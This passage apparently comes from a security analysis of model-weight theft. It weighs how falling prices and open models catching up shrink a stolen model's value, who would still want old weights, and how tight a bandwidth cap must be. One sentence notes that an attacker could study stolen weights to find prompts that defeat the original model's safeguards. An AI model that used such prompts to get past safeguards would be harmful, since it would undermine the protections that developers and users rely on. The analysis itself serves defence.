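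Falling prices further reduce the stolen model's value to anyone who wants it to save money. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of test performance falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, the price drops by 6 to 9% during a 14-day theft and by 47 to 60% during a 144-day one. The thief also has to pay for hardware to run the stolen model, and newer models that match it may cost much less to run.

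### Who would still want an old model

A slow theft already looks like a poor investment for ordinary commercial use. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that Anthropic earns its revenue from. A company that wants those abilities can download either model without waiting five months or risking prosecution.

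Someone planning cyberattacks has more to gain. AISI treats the lag in cyber skills as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. A thief who obtained a closed model during that time could use it against systems that defenders had not yet fixed. Even a few weeks of advantage might be enough, so a transfer that took up most of the stolen model's useful life could still be worthwhile.

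The average time open developers take to match closed models is a poor guide to this case. AISI reports that two closed models in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen since testing began. A thief would most want a model like these, and open developers might take longer than usual to match it.

A rival developer might also want the weights of a model that was no longer ahead. The weights could reveal unpublished design choices or serve as a starting point for further training. An attacker might study them to find prompts that defeat the original model's safeguards, which would be useful for as long as customers were using that model or a closely related one. Test scores are a poor guide to how long the weights would stay useful for either purpose.

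The lags above count from a model's public release, but a thief can start copying as soon as the weights exist. If a developer used a model internally for six months before releasing it and open models took another four months to catch up, the useful life would be ten months. To make copying 1.56 TB take that long, the cap would have to be about 0.5 Mb/s instead of 1.2 Mb/s. A cap that tight is more practical before release than after, because the model has no customers yet.
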